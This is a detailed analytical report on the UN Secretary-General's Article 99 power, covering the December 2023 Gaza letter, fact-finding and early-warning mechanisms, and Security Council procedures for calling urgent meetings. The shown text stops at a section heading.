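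Lie came closest to being punished for using Article 99. After he backed the UN's defence of South Korea, the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment in October 1950. The General Assembly extended his term, but the Soviet government refused to recognise him as Secretary-General, and he announced his resignation in 1952. His support for the war effort as a whole angered the Soviet government, and his statement to the Council was only a small part of that support. Similarly, the Soviet Union voted for the resolution that followed Hammarskjöld's Congo letter, but two months later it objected to how he was running the operation and demanded that a committee of three replace him.

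The timing of the formal uses gives this explanation some further support. All four uses on JURIST's list came in a Secretary-General's second term, when he had less to lose. In 2017, his first year, Guterres wrote about Myanmar and then denied having formally invoked the article. The Council recommended him for a second term in June 2021 (UN News, *António Guterres nominated by Security Council for second term as UN chief*, 2021), and he named the article over Gaza nearly two years into that term. Waldheim similarly wrote his letter on Lebanon in the year he needed reappointment and made his formal request over Tehran in his second term.

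If formal uses were equally likely in either term, all four would fall in the second about one time in sixteen. That is suggestive, but four cases are weak evidence. Waldheim still wanted a third term when he wrote about Tehran, although a letter on behalf of American hostages was unlikely to offend Washington. Hammarskjöld invoked the article over Tunisia when the accused was France, a permanent member. Annan and Ban each served a full second term without formally invoking it. The permanent members may have more influence at the first appointment, when they can choose someone unlikely to surprise them, and a cautious person tends to stay cautious after reappointment.

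The candidates to succeed Guterres were in this position publicly in 2026. Article 99 had already been one of the popular topics in 2016, when candidates first took part in public dialogues, according to Devex, a news outlet on international development. Many people then hoped that Guterres would use it actively. AFP's *UN leadership hopefuls stress need for peace and restoring confidence* (2026) reports that in the April 2026 dialogues the candidates avoided positions that might antagonise the states choosing among them. However, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica told the Assembly that the next UN chief "needs to take a risk", according to Modern Ghana's version of the AFP report.

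The Straits Times' *UN chief candidates make case for restoring world body's stature* quotes two candidates at a televised event on 23 July. Michelle Bachelet of Chile spoke of the importance of sounding an alarm that could "help to produce a change". Rafael Grossi of Argentina said that "nice words won't do" if a member state started a conflict, and that the UN should restore its credibility and then "use the tools at hand". Either candidate could hold to these remarks and invoke Article 99 often or never. Promising to invoke it against a permanent member's wishes would give that member a reason to veto the candidate, so vague answers are poor evidence of what any of them would do in office.

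The Council had still not chosen anyone after its tenth informal ballot on 30 November, which equalled the record from 1996. Every candidate had at least one permanent member against them. According to The National's *UAE's Nusseibeh makes gains in race to become next UN leader* (2026), Grynspan led with eleven votes to four, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes to five, with one permanent member opposed. The nomination dates in Republic World's *Process To Elect the 10th UN Secretary-General on* (2026) show that Nusseibeh and three of the other seven remaining candidates entered the race after the June dialogues, while Bachelet and Macky Sall of Senegal, who had both taken part in April, withdrew.

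Ivonne Baki, a late entrant, proposed limiting the next Secretary-General to a single five-year term. According to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*, she argues that the holder could then make hard decisions without worrying about re-election. A single term would remove the pressure of reappointment but not the veto over the first appointment.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. After the tenth ballot, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said that if the Council could not agree on a successor, it would at some point have to consider "some type of caretaker or interim options". The power to invoke Article 99 would then presumably pass to an interim Secretary-General whom all five permanent members could tolerate. That person might well be hoping for the permanent job.

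## The Article 99 letter on Gaza in December 2023

António Guterres formally invoked Article 99 on 6 December 2023, the first time a Secretary-General had done so since 1989. The war in Gaza was by then two months old, and the Security Council was already meeting about it regularly. That makes the case a poor test of Article 99 as an early warning, but a better one of what an invocation adds when members already know about a crisis and can't agree on what to do.

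### The Council's first two months

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed more than 1,200 people. The attackers took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with airstrikes and, from 27 October, a ground operation.

The Council's first vote on a ceasefire was on a Russian draft on 16 October. Five members voted for it, four voted against (France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and six abstained, according to Human Rights Voices' *Russian drafted Security Council resolution*, a page on an advocacy site. The draft needed four more votes to pass. Two days later Brazil put forward its own draft, and Russia proposed an amendment calling for an immediate humanitarian ceasefire. Security Council Report's *The Middle East, including the Palestinian Question* (2023) records that seven members supported the amendment, again too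 few, and that the United States then vetoed Brazil's draft. Russia and China vetoed another text later that month. With the Council blocked, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on 27 October.

On 15 November, the Council finally adopted a text drafted by Malta. Resolution 2712 called for "urgent and extended humanitarian pauses" and the release of all hostages. It was the Council's first resolution on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict since 2016, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Welcomes Adoption of First UN Security Council Resolution on Israel-Palestine Conflict* (2023).

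A seven-day pause in the fighting followed in late November, and 110 hostages went free. It is not clear that the Council had much to do with the pause. Russia's representative said that regional mediators had arranged it with Israel and Hamas, and that it had nothing to do with the resolution. The American representative credited his own country's diplomacy, together with Qatar and Egypt. Fighting resumed on 1 December, and Israel launched a major offensive in southern Gaza.

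### The letter of 6 December

Guterres sent his letter to the Council's President, José Javier de la Gasca López Domínguez of Ecuador, late on a Wednesday morning. He cited Article 99 in its first sentence (United Nations, 2023).

The sentence departs from the article in one respect. Article 99 covers a matter that "may threaten" international peace, whereas Guterres wrote of one that "may aggravate existing threats" to it. The change was slight enough that Just Security quoted his phrase as if it came from the Charter. He did not explain it, but it suits a warning that a war the Council had been discussing for two months was about to get much worse. It also avoids attributing the threat to either side. The phrase probably stays within the article, since anything that aggravates a threat to peace also threatens peace. Hammarskjöld's appeal over Tunisia in 1961 was a loose precedent, since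 the Council was already meeting then too.

Much of the letter describes conditions in Gaza, but its central argument is a forecast. Guterres expected public order to break down completely soon, which would make even limited aid impossible. He warned that epidemics and pressure for mass displacement into neighbouring countries could follow. Possible displacement was his clearest link between a humanitarian disaster and international peace. His forecast carried some authority because the UN was running much of the aid operation. At least 130 staff of UNRWA, its agency for Palestinian refugees, had died, and only 14 of Gaza's 36 hospitals were even partly working.

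Guterres did not ask for a meeting, and under Rule 3 he did not need to. He urged the members to help avert a catastrophe and repeated his appeal for a humanitarian ceasefire, so a meeting alone would not have achieved his aim. UN Geneva's *Guterres invokes most powerful tool Article 99* (2023) reports that his spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, called the letter a "dramatic constitutional move" and said Guterres hoped it would put more pressure on the Council, and on other governments, to demand a ceasefire.

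### The two meetings of 8 December

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), the Council's Arab member, circulated a draft resolution shortly after Guterres sent the letter. The draft demanded an immediate humanitarian ceasefire and the unconditional release of all hostages, and stated that the Council was "acting upon" the letter. Members had until 11 a.m. the next day to comment. That afternoon the UAE put a revised text under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. The United Kingdom and the United States objected, but the UAE asked for a vote anyway.

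According to Security Council Report, the United Kingdom proposed calling for another truce instead of a ceasefire, and the United States proposed encouraging efforts to restore the pauses. Both objectors also wanted the Council to condemn the attack of 7 October.

The Council met to discuss the letter at 10.05 on Friday morning, just under two days after it was sent. Guterres told the members that the conditions for effective aid delivery no longer existed. Between 3 and 5 December the UN could distribute aid in only one of Gaza's five governorates, according to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2023).

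Gilad Erdan, the Israeli ambassador, objected to a ceasefire and to the use of Article 99. He said that a ceasefire had been in place on 6 October and that Hamas had broken it the next day. He argued that a new one would leave Hamas in control of Gaza and remove the military pressure he considered necessary to free the remaining hostages. He also said that Hamas had fabricated the casualty figures presented to the Council. On Article 99, he asked why nobody had invoked it over Ukraine, Syria or Yemen, where the numbers of dead and displaced were enormous.

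Erdan's question about Article 99 is fair. Governments were already calling meetings on those wars, but they had done so on Gaza too, so this does not answer it. Guterres said his decision was unprecedented because the situation was. He called the deaths of his staff the largest single loss of life in the UN's history and warned that the aid system was about to collapse. These are good reasons for a Secretary-General to speak out, but they have more to do with the UN's own role in Gaza than with how much the war endangered international peace compared with the others. Using Article 99 selectively is lawful, but it exposes a Secretary-General to the charge of bias.

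The members negotiated behind closed doors after the morning meeting and voted at 3.47 p.m., according to a timed log in the United Nations' *US vetoes resolution on Gaza which called for ‘immediate humanitarian ceasefire’* (2023). Thirteen voted in favour, the United States voted against and the United Kingdom abstained.

The main reason Robert Wood, the American deputy representative, had given that morning was that an immediate ceasefire would leave Hamas in power and lead to another war. According to the UN Security Council's record of the afternoon, he added after the vote that the sponsors had rushed the process and ignored nearly all of Washington's proposals. The draft did not condemn Hamas, acknowledge Israel's right to defend itself or call for the Red Cross to have access to the hostages. Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, said her government wanted further and longer pauses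 but could not vote for a text that failed to condemn what Hamas had done. She argued that calling for a ceasefire ignored that Hamas was still holding hostages.

The thirteen members that voted for the draft did not fully agree on it. Mohamed Abushahab of the UAE said that saving lives had to come first and that resolution 2712 had not been enough. Zhang Jun of China argued that only a ceasefire could prevent a regional war and keep a two-state solution possible. But Switzerland voted for the draft on the understanding that a humanitarian ceasefire meant a pause of limited length that did not affect Israel's right to defend itself. Ghana thought the text could have condemned Hamas, and France regretted that the Council had again failed to do so. Albania said that the ceasefire must not give Hamas a chance to regroup.

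### The General Assembly and the second resolution

After the vote, Riyad Mansour, the Palestinian observer, said his side would seek to resume the General Assembly's emergency special session. The Arab and Islamic groups of states requested it, and on 12 December, four days after the veto, the Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution demanding an immediate humanitarian ceasefire. The official count was 153 in favour, 10 against and 23 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Protection of civilians and upholding legal and humanitarian obligations*, 2023). The United States voted against and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Human Rights Voices.

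The Council's next resolution on Gaza was narrower and dealt with delivering and monitoring aid. The UAE drafted it, and Security Council Report noted that members postponed the vote several times from 18 December to allow more negotiation. On 22 December the Council adopted it as resolution 2720 by thirteen votes, with the United States and Russia abstaining, according to UN News' *Security Council adopts key resolution on Gaza crisis; Russia, US abstain* (2023). The resolution demanded the safe and unhindered delivery of aid at scale throughout Gaza. The United States vetoed an oral amendment the same day, according to the United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2023).

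Four days later Guterres sent the Council his options for monitoring resolution 2712. He had mentioned in his 6 December letter that he was preparing them, although he considered monitoring untenable under the conditions at the time.

### Whether the letter had any effect

By the standard that Dujarric set, the letter failed in the Council, which did not demand a ceasefire that month. Just Security's alert, which the International Crisis Group published on 7 December, predicted that the letter would trigger another meeting without changing the politics that had kept the Council from acting. It also predicted that a permanent member would probably veto the UAE's draft and that the debate would then move to the Assembly. All of this happened within five days. The accuracy of the forecast suggests that the result depended on Washington's position, which was already well known.

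But the veto alone is a crude test of the letter's effect, because the resolution would have failed however the meeting was called, and the veto does not show whether the letter influenced the other fourteen members. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, was more hopeful than Just Security and suggested that the letter could prompt the Council to return to the drafts that had failed. The Council did quickly return to the idea of a ceasefire. One could argue that the letter brought the vote forward, swayed some members or put their positions on record, and prepared the way for the Assembly.

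#### Speed

The timing suggests that the letter may have had an effect. The UAE circulated its draft within hours of the letter and cited the letter in it, and the Council voted a little over two days after Guterres wrote. At least 97 states co-sponsored the draft in less than a day.

The letter was the stated basis for the meeting, but the Council would probably have met that week anyway. At the morning meeting, Russia's representative said that his country, China and the UAE had also asked for an urgent meeting because fighting had resumed. As Council members, all three could do so under Rule 2.

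It is harder to say whether the letter was necessary for the vote. The UAE had its own reasons to hurry, since the pause had collapsed and its Council term was due to end on 31 December. Its diplomats could have written the short draft in an afternoon, or they could have had it ready for days. Just Security's remark on 7 December that the UAE was "already" pushing for a ceasefire resolution fits either possibility.

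Diplomatic files probably contain the evidence that could settle this. If the UAE had shown a draft to other Arab governments before 6 December, the letter was at most a convenient occasion for introducing it. If its diplomats were not instructed to write one until that afternoon, the letter probably brought the vote forward. Guterres's office may also have told the UAE about the letter in advance, in which case the letter and the draft were parts of one plan and it would make little sense to credit either alone. The dates of the three governments' requests for a meeting would also help.

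#### Votes

Support for a ceasefire in the Council grew from five votes on 16 October to thirteen on 8 December. Most of this change came before the letter. Seven of the thirteen had voted for the ceasefire amendment on 18 October: Brazil, China, Gabon, Mozambique, Russia, Switzerland and the UAE. Security Council Report noted before the December vote that Malta had since called for a ceasefire, and France for a truce leading to one. The votes of these nine members would have been enough to adopt the draft if no permanent member had vetoed it.

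The letter is therefore most likely to have influenced Albania, Ecuador, Ghana and Japan, although some of them may also have called for a ceasefire before it. All but Ghana cited Guterres when they explained their votes. Ecuador's ambassador referred to Guterres's warning that a catastrophe could have irreversible consequences for the region, and said that this was why Ecuador had voted in favour. Japan is perhaps the most likely of the four to have been influenced, because it had voted against Russia's draft in October. On 8 December its ambassador said that Japan took the invocation of Article 99 "very seriously".

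However, diplomats' explanations are weak evidence of their reasons. A government that had already decided how to vote could cite the Secretary-General as a respectable authority, especially if it was voting against the American position. Since October, Gaza's reported death toll had also passed 17,000, and the new draft came from an Arab state instead of Russia, whose sponsorship may have put some members off. The instructions these four governments sent their ambassadors between 1 and 6 December would be much better evidence.

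The letter also revealed little about where the United States and the United Kingdom stood. Both had voted against Russia's draft in October, and the United States had opposed all but one of the other members' drafts. The new information was that France and Japan had moved from opposition to support, and that the United Kingdom had moved to abstention. This left the United States alone in opposition, which may have embarrassed it, but it still voted against the Assembly's resolution four days later.

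#### The Assembly

The preamble to the Assembly's resolution takes note of the letter, but this shows only that the drafters knew about it and wanted to cite it. The Assembly did not need an Article 99 letter to act, since it had already voted on the war in October without one, after vetoes in the Council. The letter could have affected the date of the resolution if it brought forward the Council's vote, and therefore the veto that sent the matter back to the Assembly.

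Argentina abstained on the resolution. Its representative then expressed concern about the situation Guterres had described in his letter and at the Council, but criticised the resolution, according to the UN General Assembly's *Illegal Israeli actions in occupied East Jerusalem* (2024). Comparing the states that changed their votes between October and December with those that cited the letter would show whether the two groups overlap. Even if they do, six more weeks of war could explain most of the changes.

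#### The cost of haste

If the letter did speed up the vote, the speed also had drawbacks. Wood complained of a rushed process, and Brazil, which had co-sponsored the draft, suggested after the vote that members might try "a more effective negotiating process". The aid resolution had days of extra negotiation and passed. But more time would probably not have saved the ceasefire draft. Some of Washington's objections were to missing paragraphs that the UAE could have added, but Wood had rejected an immediate ceasefire in principle, and the draft's whole purpose was to demand one.

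The letter may have had more influence on resolution 2720. Much of the letter was about the collapse of aid, on which the United States was willing to let the Council act. On the morning of the ceasefire vote, Woodward voiced support for the Secretary-General and pressed Israel to let in more fuel and goods, according to the United Nations' *‘Nowhere in Gaza Is Safe,’ Council Told Ahead of Key Vote* (2023), though she abstained that afternoon. But the Council had already called for more aid in November, and the UAE might have drafted resolution 2720 without the letter. The letter's contribution is unclear partly because Guterres did not propose specific terms that the negotiators could have adopted, such as new arrangements for inspecting or monitoring deliveries.

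## How the Secretary-General finds out: fact-finding and early warning

António Guterres could forecast the collapse of aid to Gaza because the UN was running much of the aid operation. In most crises a Secretary-General has fewer people on the spot and has to rely on diplomats, the press and whatever governments choose to pass on, unless he can send someone to look. Article 34 of the Charter lets the Security Council investigate disputes, but the Charter has no similar article for the Secretary-General.

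### An implied power to inquire

Secretaries-General have filled this gap by reasoning from Article 99. The article lets them act on their own opinion, and they have argued that an opinion that could bring a government before the Council ought to rest on facts, so the right to act on it must include a right to gather those facts. Dorn (1995) reports this reasoning in *Keeping Watch for Peace*, a study of the office's fact-finding. Secretaries-General have also extended the argument to cover good offices, which means mediation and quiet diplomacy between governments.

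Most people would want a Secretary-General to have facts before writing such a letter, but that need does not obviously give him a power to collect them. The drafters gave the Council an explicit power to investigate but did not give him one, and he can form an honest opinion from what governments and journalists report. The best argument for the power is that his right to raise a matter nobody else will raise is of little use if he knows only what others choose to tell him. That seems enough to justify asking questions and sending an envoy to a country willing to receive one, but it does not oblige anyone to answer the questions or admit the envoy.

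Trygve Lie claimed this power in the UN's first year, when he was unsure of his standing with the Security Council. In April 1946 he described his position towards the Council as "highly floating and vague" (quoted in Ravndal 2024, *Establishing Precedents*). He suspected that its members wanted no interference from him, despite Article 99.

Lie had a chance to clarify the matter on 20 September. The Ukrainian Soviet republic, which had its own seat at the UN, had brought a complaint against Greece. The American representative, Johnson, proposed that three people nominated by Lie investigate shooting along Greece's northern borders. Andrei Gromyko, who was chairing the meeting and speaking for the Soviet Union, opposed the idea, and Johnson accepted that it could not pass. Lie then told the members that if the proposal failed, he must "reserve his right to make such enquiries or investigations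 as he may think necessary", according to the UN Security Council's *Seventieth Meeting* (1946). He would use them to decide whether to bring any part of the matter to the Council.

Gromyko answered that Lie was right to raise the question and should act according to his powers under the Charter. Nobody else asked to speak. Lie could treat this as consent, but Gromyko had not said which inquiries he thought the Charter allowed.

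Dag Hammarskjöld put the idea into practice in the late 1950s, when he stationed a representative in Amman, Jordan, as part of the UN's response to a crisis there and in Lebanon. The representative's reports were to stay private unless the situation called for publishing them. Hammarskjöld wrote that serious findings might indicate a threat to peace in the sense of Article 99, and that this possibility gave the arrangement "added weight" (quoted in *Article 99*, a chapter in the UN's survey of how the Charter has worked in practice). Governments might deal more carefully with an envoy whose reports could support a letter to the Council.

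In September 1959 Hammarskjöld lacked the facts to invoke Article 99 over Laos. He asked the Council to meet anyway, and the agenda of the UN Security Council's *847th Meeting* (1959) listed his report on a letter from the Laotian foreign minister. France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed sending a subcommittee from Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia to examine the situation. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal and could have vetoed it if the Council had treated it as a matter of substance. But the members voted ten to one that it was procedural, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the US government's published diplomatic records.

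The subcommittee's report went to Council members on 5 November, two months after the meeting. Meanwhile, Hammarskjöld planned his own visit. With the Laotian government's consent, he proposed to station a personal representative in Vientiane, the capital, to report to him on developments relevant to his duties as Secretary-General, which would give him a source he had lacked in September.

The Soviet government complained that Hammarskjöld had shown "suspicious zeal" in bringing the matter to the Council, and that the meeting had contravened the Charter because it had no substantive item. A note of 15 September in *Laos 1959-1961*, a file of correspondence and official documents, records both complaints. Hammarskjöld had left himself open to the second by choosing not to invoke Article 99.

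The Congo letter of July 1960 shows how good information can help a Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld had toured Africa that January and seen how poorly prepared the Belgian Congo was for independence, so he sent a senior official, Ralph Bunche, there in advance. Bunche was still there when the army mutinied, which allowed Hammarskjöld to describe the situation to the Council and propose a UN force at the meeting he had called. Dorn counts the Congo as early warning only "to some extent", because the fighting had already begun. He finds few better examples and notes that Secretaries-General usually learn of conflicts when everyone else does.

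The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General an explicit mandate on 9 December 1991, in its Declaration on fact-finding. The Declaration defines fact-finding broadly, as any activity designed to obtain detailed knowledge of the facts that UN bodies need to do their work. It also provides that the Secretary-General "should monitor the state of international peace and security regularly and systematically" to give early warning. The Assembly adopted the text unanimously, although the Soviet Union had for decades opposed any fact-finding that was not subject to the veto.

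After 1991 a Secretary-General no longer had to rely on implied authority alone. The Declaration's word "should" comes close to the duty that the San Francisco conference had refused to write into Article 99, although it applies to watching for threats and not to reporting them. The Declaration did not give the Secretary-General a right to assign blame, and it did not solve the problem of resources. In his annual report that same year, the Secretary-General called the information available to him "wholly inadequate". A few years later, Dorn was still asking for a unit at UN headquarters to monitor events worldwide and for regular satellite images of trouble spots.

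### What governments can refuse

The Secretary-General needs a government's permission to inspect anything inside its country. He cannot search a building, summon a witness or demand a document. Dorn proposed that the Council or a treaty should eventually let him carry out inspections in certain disputes without the state's consent.

According to Dorn, no UN body or member state has authorised a Secretary-General to gather information by clandestine or illegal means, and officials say "fact-finding" to avoid the word "intelligence". A government may offer him its own secret reports, but he then has to consider why it did so and whether he can repeat the contents in public. He can therefore find out where a tank is more easily than what the government that controls it intends. Intentions are often more important under Article 99, because it covers matters that "may" threaten peace.

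Weapons inspectors in Iraq had much stronger means of finding facts. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN special commission inspected Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and supervised their elimination. It used American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and received intelligence from governments, which eventually became eager for the commission's own findings. But the Security Council had acted under its enforcement powers against a country that had just lost a war, and a Secretary-General deciding whether to write an Article 99 letter has no comparable support.

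Governments object to inquiries on principle as well as to hide things. The main disagreement came up in the 1946 debate over Greece, when Gromyko argued that a decision to investigate "casts a shadow" on a country because it implies that the accusations have some substance. The French representative, Parodi, replied that people order an investigation because they have not made up their minds.

Parodi's logic was right, but Gromyko's political objection had some merit, since an inquiry's terms can influence who looks guilty. The complaint before the Council was against Greece, yet the American proposal also covered Greece's borders with Bulgaria and Yugoslavia. The Polish representative, Lange, said that this seemed to reverse the charges. Small states have also worried since well before the UN existed that a great power would use an inquiry as a pretext to intervene. Partly for that reason,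 governments at the Hague conference of 1907 excluded disputes that touched a state's honour or essential interests from inquiries.

These limits could matter even more in an AI emergency. Journalists and satellites can often see troops or refugees without a government's help, but a dangerous event inside a developer's computers might leave no visible sign. The Secretary-General would then depend on the company, its government or an insider to report it.

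### Attempts at routine warning

Another approach was to make warnings so regular that no single one would look like an accusation. In 1985 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar told the Council that crises often reached it too late to be prevented, and suggested that it keep the world under "continuing survey". In his 1992 report *An Agenda for Peace*, which the Council had requested at its first summit, Boutros Boutros-Ghali called for more fact-finding to help the Secretary-General meet his responsibilities, including those under Article 99. He also promised to send senior officials to capitals for consultations. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the Nordic countries said that states themselves had a duty to tell the UN about potential threats.

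The Council came closest to a continuing survey in November 2010. The United Kingdom, which held the presidency that month, invited the head of the UN's political department to brief members on anything that seriously concerned his staff, whether or not it was on the agenda. These "horizon-scanning" briefings then took place monthly for over a year, except when the United States held the presidency. According to Security Council Report, some of the countries under discussion and a number of Council members objected. The briefings became less frequent and stopped after December 2013.

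In late 2013 UN officials launched Rights Up Front, later renamed Human Rights Up Front. It was meant to bring together the parts of the UN that dealt with security, development and human rights, and it called for earlier and franker briefings to the Council, including formal ones under Article 99. Officials also began "situational awareness" briefings outside the Council's chambers, but governments still objected to being discussed by the Council's members. Security Council Report judged in 2019 that these attempts had been short-lived and that the greater attention to human rights had apparently not led officials to alert the Council to worrying signs.

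Any early warning has to name a country while its government can still plausibly deny that there is a crisis. The government then has a strong reason to complain, and members who might defend the briefing have little evidence to cite. If the warning leads to action that prevents a war, the evidence may never appear. Any briefing format would have this problem, so moving the briefings to another room or renaming them does little to solve it.

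The briefings also depended on Council members. Security Council Report describes horizon-scanning as being in the spirit of Article 99, but Sievers and Daws leave both kinds of briefing out of their survey of the article because Council members, not UN officials, customarily initiated them. A later Council president can drop a practice that a supportive one started. Members cannot withdraw the Secretary-General's right under Article 99 in the same way, though they can make using it unpleasant.

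Better information would not have solved every case. According to an independent review published in June 2019, member states did not give the UN the political support it needed to act in Myanmar before the Rohingya fled. A new warning office might not have helped in Rwanda either, because UN headquarters already had a warning and did not pass it on.

### The chemical and biological weapons mechanism

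The Secretary-General has a firmer power to investigate when someone may have used chemical, biological or toxin weapons. In 1982 the General Assembly asked him to look into such allegations with the help of experts, and in 1987 it made the arrangement permanent. The Security Council reaffirmed it the following year. UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office, sets out the procedure:

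- Any UN member state may report an alleged use to the Secretary-General, whether or not it was the victim.
- The Secretary-General considers the report and may launch an investigation, for which he does not need a vote in the Security Council.
- He can send a team to the site, drawing on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance.
- He reports the results to all member states.

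The state has to offer reasonably convincing evidence, so the Secretary-General still exercises judgement. But unlike under Article 99, he cannot begin on his own suspicion, and a government has to be willing to make the allegation. That loses the main advantage of Article 99, which is that no government has to accuse another. In return, he gets a clear mandate and a procedure that governments accepted before they knew whom it might embarrass. The guidelines, which the United Nations published in 1989, include the Assembly's request that he investigate "promptly", but set no deadline for a government to let the team in. An Assembly resolution could not impose one, because the Assembly cannot bind states in such matters.

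Since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has investigated most allegations of chemical attacks. The Secretary-General's mechanism still covers countries outside the treaty that the OPCW implements. The treaty banning biological weapons has no such organisation, so the mechanism is the only international means of investigating alleged biological attacks. UNODA has therefore concentrated on preparing to investigate these.

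The mechanism has a large roster to call on, but far fewer people have trained for the work. In July 2026 the roster contained 649 qualified experts, who could join a team in the field, along with 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). That month, sixteen experts from eleven countries took the basic course in Johannesburg, where they learned how to take samples, interview witnesses and document who had handled the evidence. It was the seventh such course since 2022. If the other six were about as large, only about one in six of the qualified experts has taken it.

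Much of the money comes from a few governments. Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom paid for the July course, and South Africa gave in-kind support. UNODA scheduled a pilot simulation exercise in Italy for the end of 2026. The mechanism has no permanent investigators, so a team's departure time would depend on which experts were free and how recently anyone had checked their details. UNODA asked roster members to update those details in April 2026, and many responded.

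The central question in a biological case is whether there was an attack at all, and even a well-prepared team might struggle to answer it. In June 2026, at a health security conference in Kuala Lumpur, UNODA led a panel on how to tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak. Public health and veterinary services would probably be the first to notice an unusual pattern of disease. The Secretary-General might therefore hear about it from doctors well before any government was ready to make an allegation. He could not use the mechanism until a government made one, but he could still write to the Council under Article 99.

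Establishing facts can take years even with the Council's backing, as it did in Syria. In 2013 the Council adopted resolution 2118, which called for the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Nearly eight years later the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still briefing members on gaps and inconsistencies in what Syria had declared, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021). The Council also created a joint UN and OPCW body to identify who had used such weapons there, but that body, unlike the Secretary-General's own mechanism, had a temporary mandate that needed renewal. In November 2016 the members extended it for only one more year.

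That independence is probably part of why the mechanism has lasted when the Council briefings did not. Its narrow scope must also have helped, because governments had already banned the use of these weapons in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. An investigator checks whether someone broke that existing rule, which a government can't easily object to in principle. Horizon-scanning was not based on any such rule, and any country could end up on the list. But the narrower scope also means that the Secretary-General can use the mechanism only after an alleged attack, so it doesn't provide early warning.

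## Urgent Security Council meetings: who can ask and how fast they happen

Governments request most of the Security Council's urgent meetings. They have their own diplomats and intelligence services, so they are usually better informed than the Secretary-General. A Council member can ask for a meeting on any subject, but if another member objects, the meeting needs nine votes to continue.

### The routes in the rules

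Council members can request a UN Security Council meeting under Rule 2 of the Council's rules. Other states and the Secretary-General can do so under Rule 3, which also covers matters that the General Assembly refers to the Council. Rule 1 lets the President call a meeting "at any time he deems necessary".

The Assembly's route is the least useful in an emergency because the Assembly has to meet and agree first, and a single Council member could have asked for a meeting long before that. According to Security Council Report, the Assembly can call the Council's attention to a situation likely to endanger peace, and should refer any question that needs coercive action to the Council.

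Rule 1 matters because it gives the President control over the timing of meetings that others request. A President who dislikes a request can't properly refuse it alone, but can delay the meeting. The President doesn't need Rule 1 to request a meeting, since the President is also a Council member and could use Rule 2.

### From the request to the agenda

A request can be informal. On 30 November 2016 the Council met on the siege of eastern Aleppo, in Syria, because France and the United Kingdom asked it to. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *France, United Kingdom call for meeting on Syria without formal request* notes that neither had to publish a letter, and that many meetings come about this way. Members still write formal letters citing Rule 2, as nine did a few days later to get a meeting on North Korea. A letter puts the request on record, which makes it harder for a President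 to let it lapse.

The President then sounds out the other members, and accounts differ on how free the President is to refuse a meeting. According to Security Council Report's handbook, the President can decline to call a meeting if they disagree with the request. But according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *20 May 2019 meeting on Ukraine, requested by Russia* (2019), the President calls any formally requested meeting unless all the members agree that it should not take place. The second account adds that some requests have lapsed because members disagreed and none would push for a vote. The difference therefore matters little in practice to a Council member, which can push for a vote itself.

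Once the President has set a time for the meeting, UN staff announce it to all member states by email and on the Council's website. Each presidency is asked to keep enough capacity free to meet "at any time and at short notice" in the Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), which collects the Council's working methods. Under Rule 8, the agenda normally has to go out three days ahead, but in urgent cases it can go out with the notice of the meeting.

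A badly worded item on the provisional agenda can cause a request for a meeting to fail. In November 2018 Russia asked for a meeting on "Violation of the borders of the Russian Federation", a title that implied Ukraine was at fault. Only four members voted for the agenda. The Council then met immediately on the same subject under an older item, which had a neutral title referring to a letter from Ukraine. A government asking for a meeting about an AI incident would do well to choose a similarly neutral title.

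Opponents can stop a meeting when the Council is adopting the agenda. The President has authority only to open the meeting, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Two procedural votes on the agenda during March 2024* (2024). If a member objects and asks for a vote, the whole Council decides whether to continue. Such votes stopped meetings on Tunisia and Morocco in 1952 and 1953.

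The President asks who is in favour of the agenda, and nine members must vote for it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On 25 March 2024 the Council opened a meeting that Russia had requested on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The meeting ended when only three members voted for the agenda, with none against and twelve abstaining. Russia tried again three days later under a different general heading and got six votes.

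If the agenda passes, the President may let the member that asked for the meeting speak first and explain why it asked. This modest privilege lets that member describe the problem before anyone else does.

### The vote on Ukraine of 31 January 2022

In January 2022 the United States asked for a public meeting about the Russian troops massing near Ukraine. Norway, which held the presidency, convened the Council on 31 January. Russia's representative asked for a vote on the agenda as soon as the meeting began, according to *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council).

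He argued that the Council was meeting on "speculations and unfounded accusations", and that discussing them in public was "megaphone diplomacy". The American representative replied that her government had already held more than 100 private meetings with Russian, Ukrainian and other European officials, and that it was time to talk in public.

Ten members voted for the agenda, one more than required, so the meeting went ahead. They were Albania, Brazil, France, Ghana, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia voted against, and Gabon, India and Kenya abstained.

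Russia's first objection would rule out almost any early warning, because a warning is about something that has not happened yet. The Council has never set criteria for which meetings are valid, so each member had to judge whether the danger was real enough to discuss. Russia invaded 24 days after the meeting. The second objection is stronger, because a public meeting can harden positions that private talks might have softened, but private talks had already been going on for weeks.

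The date probably mattered too. It was the last day of Norway's presidency, and Russia was next in the alphabetical rotation. A Russian President would still have had to call the meeting, but could have taken longer to do so.

This was also the first time the Council had discussed a particular country under the agenda item "Threats to international peace and security". Meetings on Ukraine that other members requested had usually taken place under the item named after Ukraine's letter. The "Threats" item could presumably cover an event that no existing item mentions.

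### How often objections succeed

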